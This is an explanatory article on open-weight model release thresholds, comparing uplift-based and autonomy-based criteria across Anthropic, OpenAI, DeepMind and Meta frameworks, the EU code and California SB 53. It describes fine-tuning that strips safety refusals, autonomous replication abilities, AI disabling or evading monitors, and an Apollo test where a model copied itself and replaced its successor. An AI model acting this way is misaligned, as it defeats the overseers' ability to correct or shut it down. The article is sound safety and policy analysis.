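# Open-weight release thresholds based on AI autonomy rather than weapons uplift

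## Open weights, release thresholds, uplift and autonomy

Open weights are the parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. A release threshold is a stated level of capability or risk above which a developer withholds the weights or releases them only with restrictions. Developers usually base these thresholds on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using the model, and focus mainly on biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An autonomy threshold would instead be based on the model's ability to work for a long time without supervision, obtain money and computing power, and keep copies of itself running.

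### What publication changes

The weights of a language model are numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and their final values hold what the model has learned. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte. A developer who publishes the weights therefore gives away the result of all that training in a file that fits on a portable disk.

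An open-weight release lets people download a model's weights, while "open source" usually implies that the training data and code are available as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and then to releases that include everything. The step that matters here is the one where the weights leave the developer's servers.

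Before releasing a model's weights, the developer can see incoming requests, filter answers, close customers' accounts and replace a faulty version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but people who already have copies keep them. A licence does not help much either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes,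 which Meta's licence forbade.

Publishing the weights also weakens the refusals that developers train into their models. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, or fine-tune them, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo the safety training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Most users lack the skill to do this, and for the largest models they also lack the hardware, but they may not need either because one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the result. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, since nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned, but its record is mixed. Some developers have greatly reduced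 models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, while the filtering that researchers applied to gpt-oss had little effect.

A developer can open a closed model later but cannot make it closed again once its weights are published. Staged release, which gives access first to vetted users or through a hosted service, delays publication but does not make it reversible. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its model GLM-5.3 this way. Security partners tested it first, a hosted service came next, and the weights followed only after the safety evaluations were complete.

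Open weights also have benefits, so withholding them is not the obvious default. They let researchers study a model's internals, let hospitals or firms run it on their own machines without sending data away, and let developers adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. A release threshold is meant to mark the point at which the risks outweigh such benefits.

### Uplift and marginal risk

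Uplift is how much better people do at a task with access to a model than without it. An uplift study gives one group the model, gives another group only the internet or some other baseline, and compares their performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this comparison when it defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools".

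Marginal risk is the difference in risk between releasing a model and not releasing it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an early statement of the idea for open models, defines it as the increase in risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. A model may give a novice substantial uplift and still add little marginal risk if an equally helpful model is already free to download.

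Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on questions about the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and about the same as open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Compared with those open models, the release added little. It is less reassuring that the model scored close to the closed one, because OpenAI can monitor the closed model. Bengio and colleagues point out another weakness of judging releases by how much they add, which is that a series of small additions can raise the total risk substantially while each one looks acceptable.

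### The four parts of a threshold

A usable threshold must specify a harm to avoid, an indicator that testers can measure, a cut-off on that indicator, and a consequence when a model crosses it.

One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No test before release can measure that harm. To assess whether a model could help with biological weapons, the developer instead uses a measure such as its score on questions about laboratory work, and sets in advance an "indicative" score at which it will treat the model as possibly dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for this substitution because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. But inferring severe harm from the score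 requires a chain of assumptions about who would use the model, what else they would need and how often they would fail.

The cut-off has to be precise enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on the same model, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends. For open weights, the testers must also settle which version of the model they are judging. Tse and colleagues argue that it should be the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from the weights. Testers approximate it by malicious fine-tuning, which means removing the refusals and trying to raise the harmful capability. Testing the version that the developer intends to publish, with its refusals intact, would give too low a score.

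Open release matters most for what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a company may go ahead with a model if its capabilities fall below the threshold, or if they exceed it and the company has put adequate safeguards in place. A company that publishes weights, unlike one that runs a closed service, mostly cannot rely on the second condition, because users may remove its safeguards within a week. Tse and colleagues therefore sort models into three zones, with full release in the green zone, staged or restricted release in the yellow, and no release in the red until the developer has re-evaluated the model.

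### Three layers of autonomy

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes how the model and scaffold work together as an agent. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. The scaffold carries out the action on a computer, adds the outcome to the text, and sends the whole record back for the next choice. A better scaffold can turn the same weights into a more capable agent, and anyone can write a new scaffold after release, so a test with a poor one understates what the weights allow.

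Autonomy in such agents covers three separate abilities. The simplest is long unsupervised work, as when a user hands over a software project and the agent finishes it without anybody checking the steps. Testers often express this as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. The user still pays for the computing and can switch the agent off. Customers want this ability, so a limit on it alone would restrict a lot of useful software.

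Resource acquisition means obtaining money, accounts or computing power that the agent can keep using, which is a different skill from spending what someone else has provided. Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents ready-made accounts for most tasks, because the agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers and the testers wanted to see how they handled the other steps. An agent might therefore do well at renting and configuring a server with a provided account but be unable to get a server on its own.

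Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, combines the ability to acquire resources with the ability to set up working copies of oneself and to adjust to obstacles without human help. The term comes from Kinniment and colleagues' work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was formerly called ARC Evals. METR first put the idea forward in July 2023. An agent is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

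- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or other assets, into additional computing power;
- set up copies of its weights and scaffold on further machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

Replication is thus one component of ARA. An agent that starts a copy of itself on a machine its testers supplied has shown only the third ability. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts only three of METR's twelve original test tasks as relevant to self-replication.

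Kinniment and colleagues' definition does not require an agent to steal its own weights or escape from its developer's computers. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk once outsiders had the weights and could fine-tune them to push the agent towards its limits. METR had leaks and thefts in mind, but this also suits the definition to open release, which deliberately gives outsiders the weights.

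The danger they describe depends on how many copies run and for how long. Thousands or millions of copies running for years could spend their income on more copies or on training better successors, and at that scale even crude activities such as blackmail would do serious damage. Barnett adds that some systems capable of ARA might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm, which bears directly on where to set a threshold. He nevertheless lists the release of autonomous models as a separate route by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates it almost impossible to reverse.

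The four parts of a threshold look like this when the biological example stands beside one built on ARA:

| Part | Uplift example: biological weapons | Autonomy example: ARA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | A person uses the model's help to kill or gravely injure thousands | Copies of an agent pay for their own computing and nobody can shut them down |
| Indicator | Score on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, after malicious fine-tuning | Share of practical tasks that an agent completes, with the best available scaffold and fine-tuning |
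| Cut-off | A score that the developer fixes before testing | A level of success that testers accept as evidence of all four abilities together |
| Consequence | The developer withholds the weights or stages the release | The same, if a developer adopts the threshold for release |

The last cell contains an "if" because Kinniment and colleagues proposed ARA as a guide for security, monitoring and alignment, and set no rule for publishing weights. They deliberately chose tasks easier than ARA itself, so failure would be strong evidence that an agent lacked the full capability, but success would show little. The four agents they tested, built on the 2023 models GPT-4 and an early Claude, completed only the easiest tasks.

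### Ability and inclination

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. One agent might be able to open accounts and rent servers but never do so unless a user asks. Another might do so unasked because extra computing power would help with its task, even though nobody intended the task to include that.

Kinniment and colleagues stated explicitly that their 2023 tests measured only capability. When an agent refused a step, as happened ten times in one run, the human overseers overrode the refusal and let the run continue. The simplest agent had standing instructions to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". If it had collected resources, that would have shown that it could follow the instruction, but not whether agents without the instruction would do the same.

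Capability is a better basis than tendencies for open-weight release thresholds, because users can change a model's tendencies after release, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety training. Someone who downloads a popular model may also well instruct it to use the capability.

A model's propensities still affect what kind of harm an autonomy threshold addresses. If a criminal orders an agent to earn money and copy itself, the agent has given that criminal uplift, and the main difference from a cyberattack is that the agent may continue after its owner loses interest or is arrested. If the agent does these things unasked, no one intended the harm. Both cases can end in loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Kinniment and colleagues considered both cases. *The 2026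 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses open-weight models and loss of control under separate headings, and the section on open-weight models focuses on misuse.

### The question and three answers

Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that there was no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights. The question is whether that decision should depend on the model's autonomy, either alongside weapons uplift or instead of it.

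One position is that developers should base open-weight release decisions on biological, chemical and cyber uplift alone. Tse and colleagues lend it some support. They leave loss of control out of the risks they identify because, they argue, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

Another view is that autonomy needs its own threshold, because a model that can sustain and copy itself poses a danger that tests of how much it helps human attackers would not detect.

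The remaining position is to set no fixed capability threshold and to judge each release by what withholding the weights would achieve. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that this depends on whose access withholding delays and what that delay prevents.

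## What company frameworks and laws measure before a release

Most leading developers publish a frontier safety framework that sets capability levels in advance and commits them to a response when a model reaches one. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each included a level for an agent that could copy itself and, in most versions, support itself financially. By April 2025 all three had dropped or demoted that level and placed more emphasis on a model's ability to automate AI research. Meta, which publishes weights, added loss of control to its framework in April 2026 but left resource acquisition and replication out of the binding part. Lawmakers have been more willing to name loss of control, but none has written a separate autonomy rule for open weights.

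### Replication levels that companies wrote and then changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 ranked models by AI Safety Level, a scale based on laboratory biosafety levels. A model could reach level 3 by raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing early signs of autonomous replication, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of practical tasks. At level 3, the company had to protect the weights more strictly against theft and add safeguards against misuse before deploying the model. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so the policy addressed theft of the weights rather than their publication.

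OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy", and graded each from low to critical. Autonomy became critical if a model could survive and replicate profitably in the outside world with minimal human instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research with no human involved. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing a model that still scored critical with them. A high autonomy score could therefore block a release on its own. But the high level concerned machine-learning engineering, and replication was a criterion only at the critical level.

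Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 included an autonomy level for models that could acquire resources on their own and use them to run and sustain additional copies of themselves on rented hardware. This is close to METR's definition of ARA. If early-warning tests showed a model approaching the level, DeepMind was to prepare a response that combined tighter security for the weights with limits on deployment.

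In October 2024, Anthropic made automated AI research the capability that triggers safeguards and turned general autonomy into a checkpoint. A model that could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours would get further testing, but would not need new safeguards for that reason alone. DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced its autonomy level with levels for accelerating or automating machine-learning research and for instrumental reasoning, meaning a model's ability to work out how to undermine human control.

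OpenAI followed in April 2025. It kept three tracked categories (biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to a list of research categories. Tracked categories have a high level, which requires safeguards before deployment, and a critical level, which requires them during development. Research categories have no such levels, and OpenAI commits only to studying those risks further. Before publishing gpt-oss that August, OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned it for biology and cybersecurity.

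None of these texts is final. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its rules.

### Meta's first framework

Meta's documents bear more directly on open release, because the company published the weights of its Llama models for years. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, worked back to threat scenarios describing how someone might cause them, and then listed the capabilities that person would need from the model.

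A risk had to meet four criteria to be included. Testers had to be able to trace and simulate a causal path to the harm. The harm had to be devastating and potentially irreversible, and impossible to cause with existing tools. Its effects had to be immediate or irreparable. OpenAI adopted nearly the same list two months later and added that the risk must be measurable.

Meta said it covered only two domains because starting with outcomes let it concentrate on the most urgent ones instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks from particular capabilities" that its technology might not plausibly present. It did not want to assign risk to a model just because the model had a certain capability. Autonomy is such a capability, and the 2025 framework did not count it as a risk on its own.

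Meta's framework treated autonomy as a means of attack. Its cyber scenarios included fully automating an intrusion into a well-defended corporate network, and long-running scams from the first message to the movement of the money. For the scams, Meta listed long-term planning and execution over many steps among the capabilities to test, so testers would have measured long unsupervised work, but only for its usefulness in fraud.

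Meta classed a model as high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario, with the instruction "Do not release". If a model uniquely enabled a scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without it, Meta classed it as critical and would stop development. Both rules covered open-weight models, because Meta's definition of release ranged from closed products to full publication. The cut-off was less strict than the rules, because Meta conceded in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift, and it left the final decision to senior staff advised by experts.

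### Loss of control in the April 2026 framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this document on 7 April 2026. It adds loss of control as a third domain. Meta applies the term only to systems that could have a significant effect in the real world. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open weights.

Meta thinks many of the disasters that might follow are unforeseeable, so instead of listing them it looked for controls that many routes to disaster would have to get past. It chose its ability to understand a system before deployment and its ability to oversee the system afterwards. Meta treats the failure of each control as an outcome and attaches two threat scenarios to it.

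- "Loss of ability to evaluate AI safety before deployment" could come about because "new capabilities and behaviors emerge faster than the organization's evaluation processes", or because "AI performance in testing environments consistently fails to predict deployment behavior".
- "Loss of ability to monitor AI behavior during operation" could come about because "AI disables or corrupts monitors to reduce oversight and accomplish its objectives", or because it "evades monitors through strategic behavioral adaptation".

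The enabling capability for the first of these scenarios is autonomy, meaning the ability to do an AI researcher's work consistently and without help. The other three depend on how well a model can tell that someone is testing or monitoring it and act accordingly. In all four, a developer loses control of a system that it is building or running. Whoever operates a model controls its monitoring, and after an open release Meta operates only some of the copies. Meta does not explain how the monitoring scenarios apply to copies that others run. It does state that loss of control may occur "with similar probability with any type of deployment", including deployment inside the company.

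Testing runs in two stages. At the checkpoint, testers assess whether a model can consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately vary its performance on safety tests when an evaluation is designed to elicit this, or carry out a competing side task without spoiling its main one. A model that can do none of these is rated "moderate or lower", while any other model faces harder tests, such as research tasks typical of a senior engineer at Meta, or getting past monitoring systems without detection. The assessors decide between high and critical only if the model seems able to contribute substantially to a threat scenario.

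Meta's framework also sets propensity criteria for models that pass the checkpoint. Its examples are a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, and at most 50 per cent on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goal.

Meta discusses the abilities central to an autonomy threshold in a later section on emerging outcomes. It describes a possible "loss of ability to contain AI", which could happen if a model stole its own weights or autonomously acquired computing power, money or other resources, "including through autonomous replication". Meta considers existing evaluation methods too immature to bring such outcomes into the framework, so it sets no tests, cut-offs or consequences for them. The same list includes radiological and nuclear risks and the control of physical machines.

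Meta's framework does cover some skills related to autonomy. Under its third cyber outcome, large-scale fraud, it lists autonomously creating and managing tens of thousands of accounts, and moving money through chains of accounts with minimal human intervention. An agent would need both skills to support itself. Meta tests whether a model could help a scammer do these things, and a strong result could raise the model's cyber rating.

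The table of risk thresholds applies to all three domains. It changed between the two versions as follows.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop only if catastrophic risk is acceptable, deploy only if mitigations bring it down to moderate or lower |
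| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with validated mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

The headings now state conditions instead of prohibitions. At the high level, this changes less in practice than it appears to, because the 2025 text also included an instruction to mitigate a high-risk model down to moderate risk. The critical level is now easier to reach, because a model only has to be a material factor in a scenario during development, not indispensable to it.

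Whether a model's weights can be released depends mainly on which mitigations count. Meta requires mitigations to withstand realistic adversaries, who for an open release include people able to train the model further. If Meta is considering releasing the weights, it says it will also train the model in the dangerous domain to estimate the upper limit of its capability. It promises to update a model's safety report when the model moves from closed deployment to open release. Meta confirmed in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards cover open, API and closed models.

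A high rating for loss of control would therefore delay an open release until Meta had mitigated the risk. The mitigations it lists for this domain are better detection of suspect behaviour before and during deployment, research into keeping models monitorable, written safety cases, and tracking how far AI speeds up its own research. Most of these require Meta to run the model, and none is a safeguard that would stay with the weights after release.

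### The Muse releases

Meta has applied the new framework to its Muse family of models, releasing some as closed models and others with open weights. It released Muse Spark as a proprietary model on 8 April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg promised the same day that the family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

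Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta lowered the chemical and biological rating by training the model to refuse, adding systems that block dangerous answers, and watching for persistent misuse by individual users. These steps suit a service that Meta hosts. The assessment included no malicious fine-tuning, because Meta assumed users would not have the weights.

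Meta based the loss-of-control rating on how far the model fell short of set marks:

- Muse Spark solved 42.9 per cent of a hard set of software problems, each of which would take a person more than an hour. Meta treats about 50 per cent as the sign of sufficient engineering ability.
- It won a medal in 15.8 per cent of 30 machine-learning competitions, against a mark of 60 per cent.
- It beat the best published human result on 5 of 20 research tasks, and did so inconsistently.
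- Under monitoring, it completed both a main task and a hidden side task in 8.8 per cent of attempts. Meta's mark for worrying ability to get past monitors is 60 per cent.

The software result was close to the threshold, and the others were far from it. Meta also warned that a different scaffold or more computing power could change the scores.

Muse Spark's behaviour was less reassuring. On Agentic Misalignment, it took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of cases, just under the framework's example limit of 50 per cent. Apollo Research, an outside tester, placed it in scenarios where its assigned goal conflicted with the company's and a successor was about to replace it. When strongly prompted to pursue its goal, the model often copied itself to another server and replaced the successor.

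That is the closest result in the report to self-replication, and it did not inform the rating. Meta filed it under emerging outcomes because it considered the methods not robust enough and the scenarios artificial. The objection is partly justified. The model could already reach the server, so the test did not show whether it could obtain one, and Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. But under the current framework, even a better version of this test could not affect a release.

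In July 2026 Meta gave outside developers access to an updated model through an API, which let them supply their own tools and scaffolds. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and adds that Meta could no longer rule out the same level for cybersecurity. The rating for loss of control stayed at moderate or lower, although the average success rate on a test of whether a model can discover and overcome constraints in its environment rose from 29.3 to 55.1 per cent. Harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment evaluation fell to 1.1 per cent.

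In August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, the first open model in the family, under a permissive licence. It has 30 billion parameters, which fit on a good home computer, and Meta built it for autonomous tasks, including long chains of tool use and recovery from failed steps. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's safety staff assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence".

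Meta tested chemical and biological capability directly. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, Glimmer scored 37.0 per cent, against 48.0 for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from China. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats, a marginal-risk argument of the kind described in the previous section. It ran no such separate assessment for cybersecurity or loss of control, and inferred both ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker.

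The inference is reasonable for raw ability. But the tests behind it were done on a hosted model, and Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because users of that model could not get the weights. Glimmer's users can get its weights. Glimmer, which was marketed for its ability to act alone for long stretches, was therefore released with an autonomy rating based on tests of a closed model.

Meta at first kept the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 closed, so customers could not host the model themselves, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. On 15 October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reported that the model derives from Muse Spark 1.2 and received further safety training for use outside the controls on Meta's own services. Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models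 remain available only through its interface.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta has optimised it to run on a pair of Apple desktop computers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta designed it for long jobs and for agents that manage workflows with minimal human interaction. According to the article, Meta said the model passed release criteria derived from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The April document has a different name, and the reported statement includes neither the criteria nor the results.

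The April framework suggests that, unless Muse Spark 1.2 was less capable than 1.1, such an assessment would have to show that its protections survive further training by outsiders. Muse Spark 1.1 was at or near the high level in two domains before safeguards, and several of those safeguards worked only because Meta ran the service. The measure Meta has announced is extra safety training, which fine-tuning tends to remove. Loss of control would probably not have been the obstacle, since Muse Spark 1.1 had stayed at moderate or lower in that domain.

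### Laws and official guidance

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, included autonomy in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were, or could easily be modified to be, highly capable at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful automated cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Models with built-in safeguards still met the definition, which suits open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

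The order required companies developing such models to report their safety test results to the government. Until official testing guidance appeared, the reports had to include any results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". A poor result did not bar a company from publishing its weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The order also commissioned a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, delivered it in July 2024. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions permanently, and advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. It set no release threshold for weapons uplift or autonomy.

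European law goes further on loss of control. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its recitals list models "making copies of themselves" among the risks to consider. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's obligations unless they carry systemic risk. Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code includes self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control.

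Signatories to the code must define levels of risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Their safeguards must also withstand the attacks, such as fine-tuning, that they can expect given how they plan to distribute the model. An unacceptable risk of loss of control should therefore stop an open release, although each company sets its own threshold and the code has no special limit for published weights. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

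California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. The frameworks must address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or extortion with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

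Two of those three concern autonomous conduct, a larger share than in any company framework discussed above. The law also covers open release, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. At that point, it requires disclosure and adherence to the company's own rules. So if Meta's framework has no threshold for resource acquisition and replication, SB 53 does not supply one.

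### The documents compared

| Document | How autonomy appears | What crossing the line triggers | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Early signs of self-replication | Tighter security and deployment safeguards | No separate rule |
| Anthropic, 2024 | AI research as a threshold; general autonomy as a checkpoint | Safeguards for the threshold, more testing for the checkpoint | No separate rule |
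| OpenAI, 2023 | Model autonomy as a tracked category; replication at critical | No deployment at high, no further development at critical | Within the general deployment rule |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and ARA for research only | Safeguards for the tracked category, study for the others | Within the general deployment rule |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Acquiring resources and running copies | A response plan for security and deployment | No separate rule |
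| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Machine-learning research and instrumental reasoning | Security and deployment measures, or monitoring | No separate rule |
| Meta, 2025 | Only as a means of cyberattack or fraud | No release at high | Covered, by uplift |
| Meta, 2026 | Loss of control as a domain; resource acquisition and replication listed as emerging | Mitigation before deployment at high; nothing for the emerging outcomes | Covered, with tests that allow for further training |
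| US executive order, 2023 (rescinded) | Evasion of human control; self-replication tests | Reporting to the government | Safeguards did not exempt a model; no limit on release |
| NTIA report, 2024 | No threshold | Monitoring by the government | Its subject; no restrictions advised |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Loss of control, with self-replication as a source | No release if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Covered; safeguards must suit the release |
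| California SB 53, 2025 | Unsupervised serious crime; evasion of control | Disclosure, and compliance with the company's own framework | Covered by the definition of "deploy" |

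## The case for deciding on biological and cyber uplift

Supporters of an uplift threshold think a developer should withhold weights over dangers that it can trace from cause to harm and test for before release. They argue that biological and cyber attacks meet this condition but self-sustaining agents do not yet. Their best example is gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with human experts and with models that anyone could already use.

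### Known attackers and a known path

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to carry one out seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI could give that expertise to malicious people of average ability. Testers can therefore imagine a specific person, with a motive but no training, and test whether the model provides the missing skill.

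The likely attacker in cybersecurity is different. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the gpt-oss tests, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced groups that would use AI to automate what they already do. Such groups need little instruction, so testers check whether a model can carry out an intrusion from start to finish.

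A known path also lets testers find the steps that stop most people. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that making a biological weapon takes many consecutive steps, most of them physical. If each of seven steps had an even chance of success, the overall chance would be less than 1 per cent. If AI raised the chance for two of those steps to 90 per cent, the overall chance would more than triple, but only to about 2.5 per cent. This arithmetic treats the steps as independent and allows one attempt at each, so it understates the chances of a patient attacker. But it explains why testers concentrate more on hands-on laboratory work, where most attempts would fail, than on planning. Meta reasoned similarly in 2025, when it counted only risks whose causal path testers could trace.

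Nobody has an equally detailed account of how a self-sustaining agent would cause a disaster. METR lists four abilities the agent could have, but the steps from those abilities to severe harm are still conjecture.

Uplift tests also have baselines. Testers can put the same questions to scientists with doctorates, to novices with a search engine, and to models that are already free to download, and these comparisons show whether a score is high. Time horizons also use human performance, but only to measure how long a task is, and a long task may be harmless.

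### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate, because a determined attacker can train the refusals away. They wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI was about to release.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired behaviour), access to specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using the software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few outsiders could match that software.

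OpenAI researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It kept its general ability on science questions. The version OpenAI meant to publish had scored about zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, and removing the refusals was enough to change that result completely.

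For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and to answer questions from public and in-house collections. They added material on its weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string.

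OpenAI researchers compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its high capability level in biology and cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 would probably be below that level too. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the finding that its release added little risk.

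### Results of the malicious fine-tuning

| Test | Expert mark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20 per cent | Above the expert mark, below o3 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63 per cent for a strong individual expert, 80 per cent for the experts' consensus | Between the two marks, one point above o3 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42 per cent for the median expert, 54 per cent for the higher mark | Below both marks and below o3 |
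| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 per cent for a strong expert | Below the mark and below o3, above the other open models |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | Three points below o3 |
| Simulated networks | None | 0 per cent without hints, as for every model |

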